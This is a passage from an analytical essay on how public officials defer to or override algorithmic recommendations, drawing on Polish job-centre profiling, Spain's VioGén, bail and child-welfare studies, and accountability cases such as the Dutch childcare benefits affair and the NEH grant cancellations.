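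Anyone who thinks narrower discretion is an improvement should object if the benefits agency applies its $1,000 threshold through a highlighted "refuse" button. An applicant who appeals will challenge the officer's reasons. The tribunal may correct that one refusal, but nobody will ask it to review the threshold.

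## How often officials depart from what the system offers

A highlighted "refuse" button does little harm if officers ignore it, so it matters how often they depart from the system's recommendations. The best-known counts come from Polish job centres and the Spanish police, where officials reportedly accepted the computer's result in at least 95% of cases. Officials who agreed with the system may have reached the same answer without it, so these figures don't prove that the software decides.

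### Agreement and deference

Suppose the benefits office's system makes a recommendation in 1,000 cases and the officers' final decisions match it in 950. If the officers would have reached the same decision on their own in only 900 cases, they gave up at least 50 of their 100 initial disagreements. If they would have reached the same decision on their own in 950 cases, the 95% match rate is no evidence of deference.

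The number given up is a minimum because a recommendation can also put officers off. Some of the 50 final disagreements may be cases where an officer would have agreed with the system if she had never seen its answer. For each of these, she or a colleague must have given up one more disagreement elsewhere. If *a* is the share of cases in which officers would agree with the system unaided, and *f* is the share in which they finally agree, the minimum share of disagreements given up is (*f* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), as long as *f* is at least as large as *a*. With final agreement at 95%, this gives:

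| Agreement without seeing the recommendation | Disagreements at the start, per 1,000 cases | Disagreements at the end | Minimum share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 90% |
| 70% | 300 | 50 | 83% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 95% | 50 | 50 | 0% |

An agency can't observe *a*, the rate at which officers would agree with the system on their own, once every officer sees the recommendations, but it can estimate an upper limit. It could remove the recommendations from some old files and have two officers decide each file separately. Wherever the two disagree, at least one of them must also disagree with the system. If they disagree on about 20% of the files, they must differ from the system on at least 10% on average, so *a* is at most 90%. If officers who see the recommendations then agree with the system on 95% of files, they have given up at least half of their disagreements.

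Such a test should preferably use new officers. Someone who has worked with a system for ten years may have learned to reach the decisions it recommends. Her decisions would then match its recommendations even when she couldn't see them, so the test would miss much of the system's influence on her.

An overall rate also doesn't show which cases the departures occur in. If 900 of the 1,000 cases are so clear that nobody would dispute the recommendation, and all 50 departures are among the other 100, officers are departing from the recommendation in half of the difficult cases, which suggests that they are paying attention. If the departures were spread evenly over all the cases, only five would be in difficult ones.

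### Polish job centres

Poland introduced its profiling system for unemployed people in 2014. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, it used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight, including age, gender and disability, came from registration. A clerk collected the rest in an interview, choosing from fixed answers on a screen. For example, the clerk had to match the person's answer about their main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 options.

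The software gave points for the answers, with more for those that the ministry thought made someone harder to employ. It weighted and added up the points, compared the total with fixed limits, and proposed one of three groups. People in the first group were supposed to find work quickly with little help. Those in the second received most of the services. Those in the third faced serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

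The clerk could accept the group or change it, but had to give a reason only for a change. According to early statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch, clerks changed just under 1% of results. In later research, the share was higher but still below 4%.

If clerks accepted 99% of the computer's results without deferring to it, two clerks who assessed the same people without the computer would have to agree at least 98% of the time. Even with 96% acceptance, they would have to agree at least 92% of the time. This is hard to believe, because the legal criteria were vague. The regulation listed fifteen factors, including a person's "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", without assigning weights to them.

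The ministry's changes to the formula provide a better test. It had set the points and limits so that about 20% of people in a pilot would fall into the first group, 60% into the second and 20% into the third. In 2015 it changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and expected this to affect how more than a tenth of the unemployed were classified.

If the two versions put a person in different groups, a clerk with a settled view of that person could have agreed with at most one of them. Clerks who always followed their own judgement would therefore have overridden at least one of the two results for each such person, and their override rates under the two versions would have added up to more than 10%. If the recorded rate stayed below 4% under both versions, the total was less than 8%. Some clerks must then have accepted a group they would not have chosen, unless some of their changes went unrecorded.

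Researchers found that Polish clerks sometimes entered answers with the result in mind. A clerk who thought someone belonged in the second group could pick a different obstacle from the list of 22 so that the computer would recommend that group. The log would record this as agreement. The number of overrides therefore understates how much control the clerks had, although nobody knows by how much.

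Practice also varied by area. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer's result was in effect the final decision, while in others it was only part of a broader assessment. Sometimes clerks adjusted decisions to fit what the unemployed person expected. The national rate limits how common open overrides can have been in the more independent offices. Even if a tenth of the offices, with an average number of clients, had made every override, their rate would have been just under 10%.

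The ministry also never tried to estimate anyone's chance of finding work, so clerks who accepted a result were not deferring to a better forecast. It chose the share of people in each group partly for economic reasons, so these clerks were helping to carry out a budget decision. The actual shares differed from the plan. According to official statistics in AlgorithmWatch's report, only 2% to 5% of people were in the first group and around 30% were in the third.

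Official evaluations found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. In 2018 the Constitutional Court held that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. The ruling did not depend on how often clerks had overridden the computer. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

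### Spanish police

Spanish police use VioGén to assess whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner is likely to suffer it again. An officer enters her answers to a fixed series of questions, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The officer then chooses from the protective measures attached to that level. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a woman assessed at medium risk or above has a right to police protection.

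The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, quotes officials as saying that police accept the score about 95% of the time. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* also gives it and attributes it to a 2014 study. All three figures may come from that one study.

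Eticas concludes from the 95% agreement rate that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". The rate alone doesn't establish this, partly because officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. Suppose officers judging on their own would place 60 of every 1,000 women above the computer's level and another 60 below it. If they raise the level for 50 women, the agreement rate is 95%, even though they disagree with the computer about 120. They chose not to raise the level for ten women, and the rules prevented them from lowering it for 60.

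The restriction is understandable, since a woman could be killed if an officer mistakenly lowered her score. But it makes VioGén's 95% hard to compare with the Polish figures, because a Spanish officer who thinks a score is too high will always appear to agree with it, while Polish clerks could move people in either direction.

Eticas' account of its audit, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, contains better evidence of deference. Officers raise the risk level in 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. If they raised it whenever a woman seemed to be in more danger than the computer had calculated, their workload should make no difference, unless the cases that come in at busy times are different. Eticas doesn't give the size of the drop.

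Judges may use the scores when they decide on restraining orders, so an error that officers leave uncorrected can also affect a court's decision. The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had received a negligible or low score. Officers could have raised these scores, but the count does not show how often they had information that should have led them to do so.

In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme, as The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports. The 95% figure predates the overhaul and shouldn't be used to estimate how officers treat the redesigned system's scores.

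### Officials who keep to their own judgement

Other officials have been much less willing to follow a computer. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a risk score that differed from it. They said the two differed because the algorithm gave too much weight to past records and particular risk factors, and had too little information about the family's situation. They did not object in principle to using such tools.

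These workers had a professional reason to think they had information that was missing from the score. A Polish clerk could also have information that was missing from the computer, but she had to fit what she heard into the system's fixed answers and then explain any departure from what it offered. The difference between the two groups may therefore come from their jobs as much as from the people in them.

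Officials in employment services have also ignored recommendations, and so kept real authority over their decisions. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) describes an earlier randomised pilot in which Behncke and colleagues gave a statistical targeting tool to some caseworkers and not to others. The caseworkers with the tool complied so poorly with its recommendations that the researchers found no significant difference in employment between the two groups of jobseekers.

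Rambjer's own study of the Swedish employment service uses data from 2022. An algorithm there predicts how likely a person is to find work and recommends either independent job search or a support programme. A caseworker then decides after a remote meeting. Caseworkers must record a reason if they depart from a recommended programme, but they still departed often enough for Rambjer to estimate how their departures affected employment.

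The Swedish service allocates first meetings more or less at random, so chance decides which official a person meets, as in the US asylum offices. If one caseworker departs from the algorithm twice as often as another over many meetings, the difference therefore probably comes from how they work rather than from the people they meet. An average for the whole service would hide such differences.

The Swedish records show what the algorithm recommended and what the caseworker chose, the information needed to study the effects of departures. Measuring deference also requires knowing what the caseworker would have chosen without the recommendation, which the records do not show. Researchers can find this out most easily in an experiment.

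### What officials do in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information contradicts it. Psychologists have studied it for decades in aviation and medicine, and Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) concluded in a systematic review that it was fairly robust across fields. The evidence from public administration is more mixed.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran survey experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the first, participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Those who thought it came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it, and a second study produced the same result.

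This design measures how much more people defer to advice when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person. People could follow both kinds of advice equally, and far too readily, and the experiment would show no automation bias in this sense. That possibility is almost as worrying for delegated autonomy, because a benefits officer who would defer to a colleague's shortlist as readily as to a computer's has still let somebody else narrow her choice.

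The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what one already believes. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

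Selective adherence can turn equal errors into unequal treatment. Suppose a system wrongly recommends refusal for 10% of applicants in each of two equally large groups. If officers accept 90% of these recommendations for one group and 70% for the other, 9% of the first group and 7% of the second are wrongly refused. An auditor who tested only the software would miss this difference, and one who looked only at overrides would find that officers had corrected a fifth of the mistakes and might consider this a good sign.

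A third study, this time with civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it also found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm led to discrimination. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and civil servants may differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

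Dutch police officers did prefer advice that confirmed their own views. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten and colleagues gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing, which advises police where or on whom to concentrate. Their 2 × 2 design varied two conditions in two ways each, so every officer was in one of four groups. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

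If officials always behaved like this, a high agreement rate would mostly reflect cases in which the system's recommendation matched their first impression. In the example of 1,000 cases with 100 initial disagreements, most of the 100 would remain, and final agreement would stay close to 90%. Selten and colleagues see both a benefit and a risk in this behavior, since officers may correct a faulty recommendation but may, for the same reason, reject a fair one that contradicts their prejudices.

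Confirmation can also make an officer overconfident. Suppose she suspects an applicant because of his irregular earnings, and then sees a high risk score. If those same earnings raised the score, it gives her no new information, but she may still treat it as a second opinion and close the file without asking about his work.

The experiments make it less likely that officials follow computers simply because they are computers. They do not refute the evidence from Poland, because survey participants have no clients waiting and no supervisor who will later ask about their overrides. The Polish results are difficult to explain without some deference, but working conditions may have produced it. *How Context Matters*, a study of how Polish job centre staff oversaw the profiling system, supports this reading. It argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits, and finds that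 policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect whether staff can oversee a system.

### Why officials follow

Lack of time is the simplest reason why officials accept what the system recommends. It was the main reason among Polish clerks, according to AlgorithmWatch, and it would also explain why overworked Spanish officers raise fewer scores. An officer with ten minutes for a file may suspect that the recommendation is wrong but have no time to find out why. She would probably make mistakes without the system too, but with it, being rushed always makes her more likely to accept the recommended answer.

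Accepting the system's output also takes less effort than changing it. Polish clerks had to justify only the results they changed, and IPIC's users save work by accepting what the tool proposes. The Swedish caseworkers' departures suggest that the extra effort depends on how much justification an agency demands. Selecting "high reemployment probability" as a reason takes much less effort than writing an argument that a supervisor will accept.

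Polish clerks also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. An official who accepts a bad result can say that she followed the approved procedure, while one who replaces a result and turns out to be wrong has nobody else to point to. Suppose a clerk expects three times as much blame for a mistaken override as for accepting a mistaken recommendation. If *p* is the chance, in her view, that the recommendation is wrong, she minimises her expected blame by overriding only when

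*p* > 3(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 0.75. She will accept a result that she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong, even if she has plenty of time and an override takes a single click.

Spanish officers seldom raise the scores, even though an officer would have much more to answer for if a woman died after a low score than if a woman received protection she did not need. The score may sufficiently protect officers who leave it alone from blame, and a higher level also commits the police to more work. The 5% figure does not show whether officers leave scores alone for these reasons or because they agree with them.

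Finally, officials may follow a system because they trust its assessments more than their own. Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, told ABC News that officers with a lot of experience using the tool tend to trust its result. He thinks the tool reduces the bias in professionals' subjective judgements, and wants the police to use both the tool and their own judgement. Experienced officers may trust the tool because they have seen it work, but they may also have stopped checking its results after years of routine.

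Whether such trust is justified depends on whether officials find out about the system's mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing them err. But in many offices, officials don't see the errors. When the benefits officer follows a recommendation and wrongly refuses a payment, the applicant may never appeal. The officer then has no reason to doubt that recommendation or to trust the next one less.

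Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2022) found that people still placed great trust in algorithmic risk assessments after learning that the algorithms did no better than laypeople. Most officials never get such a clear warning. The Polish ministry kept its formula secret, so a clerk could easily have supposed that the three groups were based on a forecast of people's job prospects.

An agency could find out which of these reasons matters most by changing one condition at a time. It could give some randomly chosen officers fewer cases, ask others to give a short reason for every decision, whether they accept or override the recommendation, and assure a third group that supervisors will review accepted and overridden recommendations equally. If overrides rise in one group, the pressure eased in that group was holding officers back. If they stay at 1% in every group, the officers may trust the system,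 and the agency would then have to check whether the recommendations are good enough to justify that trust.

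## Whether officials' departures improve decisions

Pressing officers to override a system more often makes sense only if their overrides tend to be right, so the accuracy of overrides matters to all three views of delegated autonomy. If overrides mostly correct errors, whoever makes them difficult harms applicants, and narrower discretion is no improvement. If they mostly add errors, giving the benefits officer the real authority that the first view needs would lead to wrong decisions for some applicants who would otherwise have received correct ones, and those who set the options would deserve some credit for limiting her choice.

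### Outcomes that never happen

An override often prevents the outcome that would show whether it was a mistake. When a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have turned up for trial.

Suppose a bail judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss a court date or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15%. An algorithm that also released 80 people would have released 70 of the same defendants, including nine of the 12 who misbehaved. Its other ten would have been people the judge jailed, so the court's records can't show how they would have behaved if released. The algorithm's misconduct rate would have been between 11% (9 of 80), if none of those ten misbehaved, and 24% (19 of 80), if all of them did. The judge's overrides reduced misconduct if more than three of the ten would have misbehaved, and increased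 it if fewer than three would have.

The behaviour of released defendants with the same scores may not show how these ten would have behaved if released. The judge may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, and they may therefore be more dangerous than their scores suggest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how such extra information compounds the problem of missing outcomes.

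*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem by estimating the misconduct rate for all defendants, including those who were detained, in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Chance largely decides which judge handles a case there, as in the US asylum offices, so a judge who released everybody would have a misconduct rate close to the true rate for all defendants. Most of the judges released between 70% and 95% of defendants, so the researchers plotted misconduct rates against release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of 14.7%.

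They then repeated the exercise for defendants at or below a given risk score, which gave the misconduct rate of an algorithm that releases exactly that group. They could move the cutoff to compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so a lenient judge doesn't seem to be making mistakes merely because she releases more people.

### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

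The study by Angelova and colleagues covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges rejected 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. At the same release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

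The second figure is much less certain than the first. Its standard error is 14 points, and it depends on the small difference between the 15.9% of defendants released by judges who went on to misbehave and the estimated 14.7% for all defendants, which itself has a standard error of one point. The 90% figure is more reliable. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. But this result depends on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

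These judges had little chance to learn anything beyond the data the algorithm used. They generally decided before the hearing, based on a short report. The hearing was held by video and lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. The report did contain some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warning from a pretrial officer that the defendant might threaten someone.

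About 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably lay in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated the judges' decisions using only the algorithm's information. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, which suggests that whatever else they considered helped them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

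In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. Experience, sex and political party did not predict who did well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but with only 62 judges, this is weak evidence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, likewise calls the evidence about the better judges' use of information suggestive.

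Officials may also override an algorithm to pursue a goal it wasn't designed for. In this city, the law gives bail judges the single aim of releasing most people while keeping misconduct low. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the weaker judges were pursuing other goals, such as preventing violent crime in particular or treating racial groups more equally. Accounting for these goals barely changed the results, and the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. The law may require a benefits officer to weigh an applicant's need against the risk of overpayment, so it would be much harder to show that the officer's overrides were mistakes.

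Pushing judges to follow algorithmic recommendations more often does not seem to improve their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three researchers found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct rates changed little, and the judges soon went back to their usual habits.

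### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some of the best evidence that officials can correct a system. Since August 2016, staff at the county's child-welfare hotline have received a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses public records to predict whether a child will enter care or be the subject of another call. Staff decide which calls to investigate, but if the predicted risk of a child entering care reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in" and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

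For some time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often recording a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. Their data covers 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, excluding those where staff had no discretion.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had wrongly labelled mandatory. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They were not noticeably good at spotting scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores.

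Staff seem to have given the score some weight while still reading the files. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label, compared with 58% of the cases that would have qualified before it, so their resistance to the tool's errors did not come from ignoring it altogether. They could still see the correct family history in the county's records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. This is a real worry, because an agency might gradually lose this protection against errors as its experienced staff leave.

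De-Arteaga and colleagues compared staff decisions with the corrected score, not with what later happened to the children. Their study shows that staff could often compensate for bad data, which is easier than noticing that a correctly calculated prediction will turn out wrong. They also found that, among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. This supports the staff's judgement, but there is no equivalent information about families the agency did not investigate, and opening a case is another decision by the same agency.

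Other people may not catch such errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Sele and Chugunova found human monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. The monitors may have lacked records like the county's to check against, which might explain the difference, but so might the task or the people.

Researchers have also asked whether the Allegheny staff's departures made the treatment of Black and white families more equal. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the tool's recommendations were more racially disparate than the staff's decisions, and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the same research as finding that staff reduced the bias by overriding erroneous recommendations. Yet in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities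 in Child Protection Systems* (2023), a draft of a 2026 journal article, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan concluded that introducing the tool had reduced racial disparities in investigations, opened cases and removals from home.

Both findings can be true. Even if decisions by staff alone and by the tool alone would each treat the groups quite unequally, decisions by staff using the tool could be more equal than either. However, Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) cites an earlier evaluation that found no "large or consistent" racial differences in the tool's effects. Two of the draft's three authors also lead a research programme on such tools. And a smaller gap between groups doesn't by itself show that the agency is investigating the right families.

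### A trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years; they saw no score for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children.

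The researchers judged the decisions by statewide hospital records, which avoid much of the missing-outcome problem because they exist for a child whether or not the agency investigated. Children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this result falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Both effects are promising but uncertain, and another trial could easily find smaller ones.

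The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, rather than by following the scores. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the scores, and seeing them did not lead the teams to investigate high-scoring children more often. It did lead them to mention custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty.

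The teams may also have recognised that a high risk doesn't show that help would do much good, and the same applies to the poor job prospects that the Austrian system predicted. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

This study did not test overrides, because the tool made no recommendations. The law did not allow Grimon and Mills to test a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so they simulated one by assuming that it would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Teams with the tool did somewhat better on harm than the simulated algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

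The trial and the bail study don't contradict each other, because the trial compares officials who have a score with officials who don't, while the bail study compares them with the score alone. An experiment by Green and Chen, summarised in *Man and machine*, made both comparisons. Participants who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. An agency can therefore find both that a tool has improved its officers' decisions and that their overrides make those decisions worse than the tool's own.

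### When departures are likely to help

The most important difference between these cases is probably what officials know that the system doesn't. In Colorado, the tool did not use the current allegation, which the teams had just heard read aloud. The agency had chosen to give the tool a narrow set of facts, partly to remind staff that their own expertise mattered. The Allegheny staff had the information from the call as well as the correct records. The bail judges had a few extra lines on a report, and using them apparently made most judges' decisions worse.

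Extra information therefore helps only if it is relevant and the official gives it a sensible weight. If the benefits officer overrides a refusal because the applicant has brought a letter showing that he lost his job last week, she is in much the same position as the Colorado teams, but if she does so because he seems honest, she is closer to the judges. An agency could ask officers to record which fact the system lacked, then check whether overrides based on such facts turn out better than those based on a different reading of the same file.

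Whether a departure improves the decision also depends on how easily the official can see the error. A missing family history is visible to anyone who opens the right record. But a forecast that someone will miss a court date can be wrong without containing any mistake a judge could find on the day. Even a well-calculated 20% risk means four out of five such people will turn up.

Officials might override algorithms more successfully if they learned how their earlier overrides turned out, but a judge can learn only about her mistaken releases. Even that information can mislead her. Angelova and colleagues found that after weaker judges heard a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, but misconduct rates did not detectably improve.

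Child-protection staff can, in principle, learn about both kinds of mistake. An investigator may find nothing wrong in a family the staff chose to investigate, and a family they left alone may be reported again. Children in the Colorado trial were reported 2.2 times on average. This feedback may help explain why these staff did better than the judges, but none of the studies varied the feedback officials received, and Grimon and Mills saw no clear sign that the teams improved during the trial.

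An agency that knew which officers made good overrides could give them more freedom. The bail judges' performance was fairly stable, since a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped predict her results in the second half. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the individual estimates were mostly too imprecise to rank the judges reliably. A small benefits office would be very unlikely to be able to tell whether an officer's good overrides reflected skill or luck.

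### Options that officials no longer have

All of these officials could still choose what the system advised against. The judges could release or detain anyone the law allowed, and the social workers could investigate a child with any score. When a system removes an option beforehand, officials cannot choose it, so researchers have no departures to evaluate. The bail results therefore do not show that the Australian aged-care assessors would choose worse funding levels than their algorithm, nor do the Colorado results show that they would choose better ones.

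The bail study gives some idea of what an agency might lose. The algorithm could recommend unconditional release, release with regular check-ins, or detention. The better judges were much more likely than the weaker ones to impose other conditions, such as addiction treatment or mental health counselling. If the city's software had offered only those three outcomes, the better judges could not have ordered treatment, and the study's main comparison would not have shown the loss because it counts only release and detention.

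## Whether those who set the options can be made to answer

If a city's bail software gave judges no way to order addiction treatment, only the people who designed, bought or approved it could explain why. It can be hard to hold any of these people responsible, for two quite different reasons.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many people contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for it. Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. A machine that keeps learning after its release may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so nobody has enough control over its behaviour to deserve the blame.

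The missing part-payment button in the benefits office illustrates the problem of many hands. Suppose a policy officer put part payment on a list for "phase two", the vendor quoted a high price for it, a manager refused to pay, and a minister would not delay the launch. Each can blame the other three, yet any of them could probably have got the button added. The policy officer may not even realise that she helped design the system. Nouws (2026) argues in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a dissertation on how public bodies design such systems, that public servants underestimate their influence on the design as long as they don't see themselves as designers.

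The formula that picked the officer's ten files would come closer to creating a responsibility gap if it retrained itself every month. But people would still have chosen what it should predict, which data it could use, and whether anyone would check the files it left out. They can answer for those choices even if they could not have foreseen that it would pick a particular applicant. Most preselection is therefore better described as a problem of many hands, especially where it works through fixed rules, menus and settings.

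*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) gives an example of how preselecting options can weaken accountability. A public servant uses software to rank job applicants. Her managers have trained her badly, given her little time and encouraged her to use the ranking for every post, even those for which it doesn't work. When a rejected applicant asks for her reasons, she truthfully answers that the ranking seemed the fairest method she had. Her answer is worth little because she doesn't know what is wrong with the method, and the applicant has no right to question her managers or the developer.

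Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, argue that a responsibility gap can have some value because being responsible for a wrong is bad for a person, even if she never feels guilty about it. If an official and a machine would wrong equally many applicants, the machine's mistakes might leave nobody responsible for wrongdoing, which they count as one reason to prefer the machine. They don't claim that this reason outweighs all others.

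Their argument does not excuse the four people behind the missing button. Concealing their roles spares them blame, but they are responsible for it even if no outsider can discover what each of them did. Loi and Spielkamp also hold that democratic self-government itself requires public accountability, whether or not it improves decisions. If so, citizens lose something when there is a gap in accountability, even if the machine makes no more mistakes than the official.

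Thompson did not accept the involvement of many hands as an excuse. He thought one should ask what each official contributed and could have known, rather than blame whoever is at the top or everybody collectively. Three large cases show how far courts and inquiries have managed to do this.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. The model considered, among other things, whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the reviewers received no information about why an application had scored highly. They could not tell when nationality had contributed to a high score, and they may have taken the fact that an application was selected as a sign that something was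 wrong with it.

For years the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. Parents who could not prove in a review that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 families, one family in ten has a small gap in its paperwork. The model sends 20% of the first group and 5% of the second for review, regardless of paperwork. Reviewers who treat everyone identically will then take the benefit from 20 families in the first group and five in the second. An investigation of the reviewers would find no discrimination, because the unequal treatment occurred when the model selected families for review.

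Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, write in a 2026 opinion piece that a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud in 2021. The date must be wrong, because the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January of that year, when most of the accusations were already years old. They also overstate the model's role. Many families came under suspicion because investigators were targeting their childminding agency, and the all-or-nothing rule came from how the authority and the courts read the statute.

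A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials in public. Its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and blamed the tax authority, the legislature and the administrative courts. This was probably accurate, but it spread the blame over three branches of the state.

The government's resignation meets Bovens's definition of a consequence, though a mild one. An election was due two months later anyway, and the same four parties eventually formed the next government under the same prime minister. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for how it had processed applicants' nationality, and €3.7 million in 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. In both cases, one part of the state paid another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation.

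### The cancelled humanities grants

In the United States, a court traced a mass cancellation of grants back to two people. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for research, books, archives and museum projects. Its chair has the legal power to award grants, normally after advice from a council of 26 private citizens. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 recipients lost grants worth over $100 million. The federal judge who heard their lawsuits used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct the process in detail in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

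NEH staff first rated the grants awarded under President Biden as having a high, medium, low or no connection to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and similar themes, which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office. Neither had any experience in government or in awarding grants. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "immigrants", and put some of the results in a list called "Craziest Grants".

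Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants that the staff had rated as unconnected with DEI. He asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI, and requested a yes or no with an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a series that brought veterans and other West Texans together to discuss war literature.

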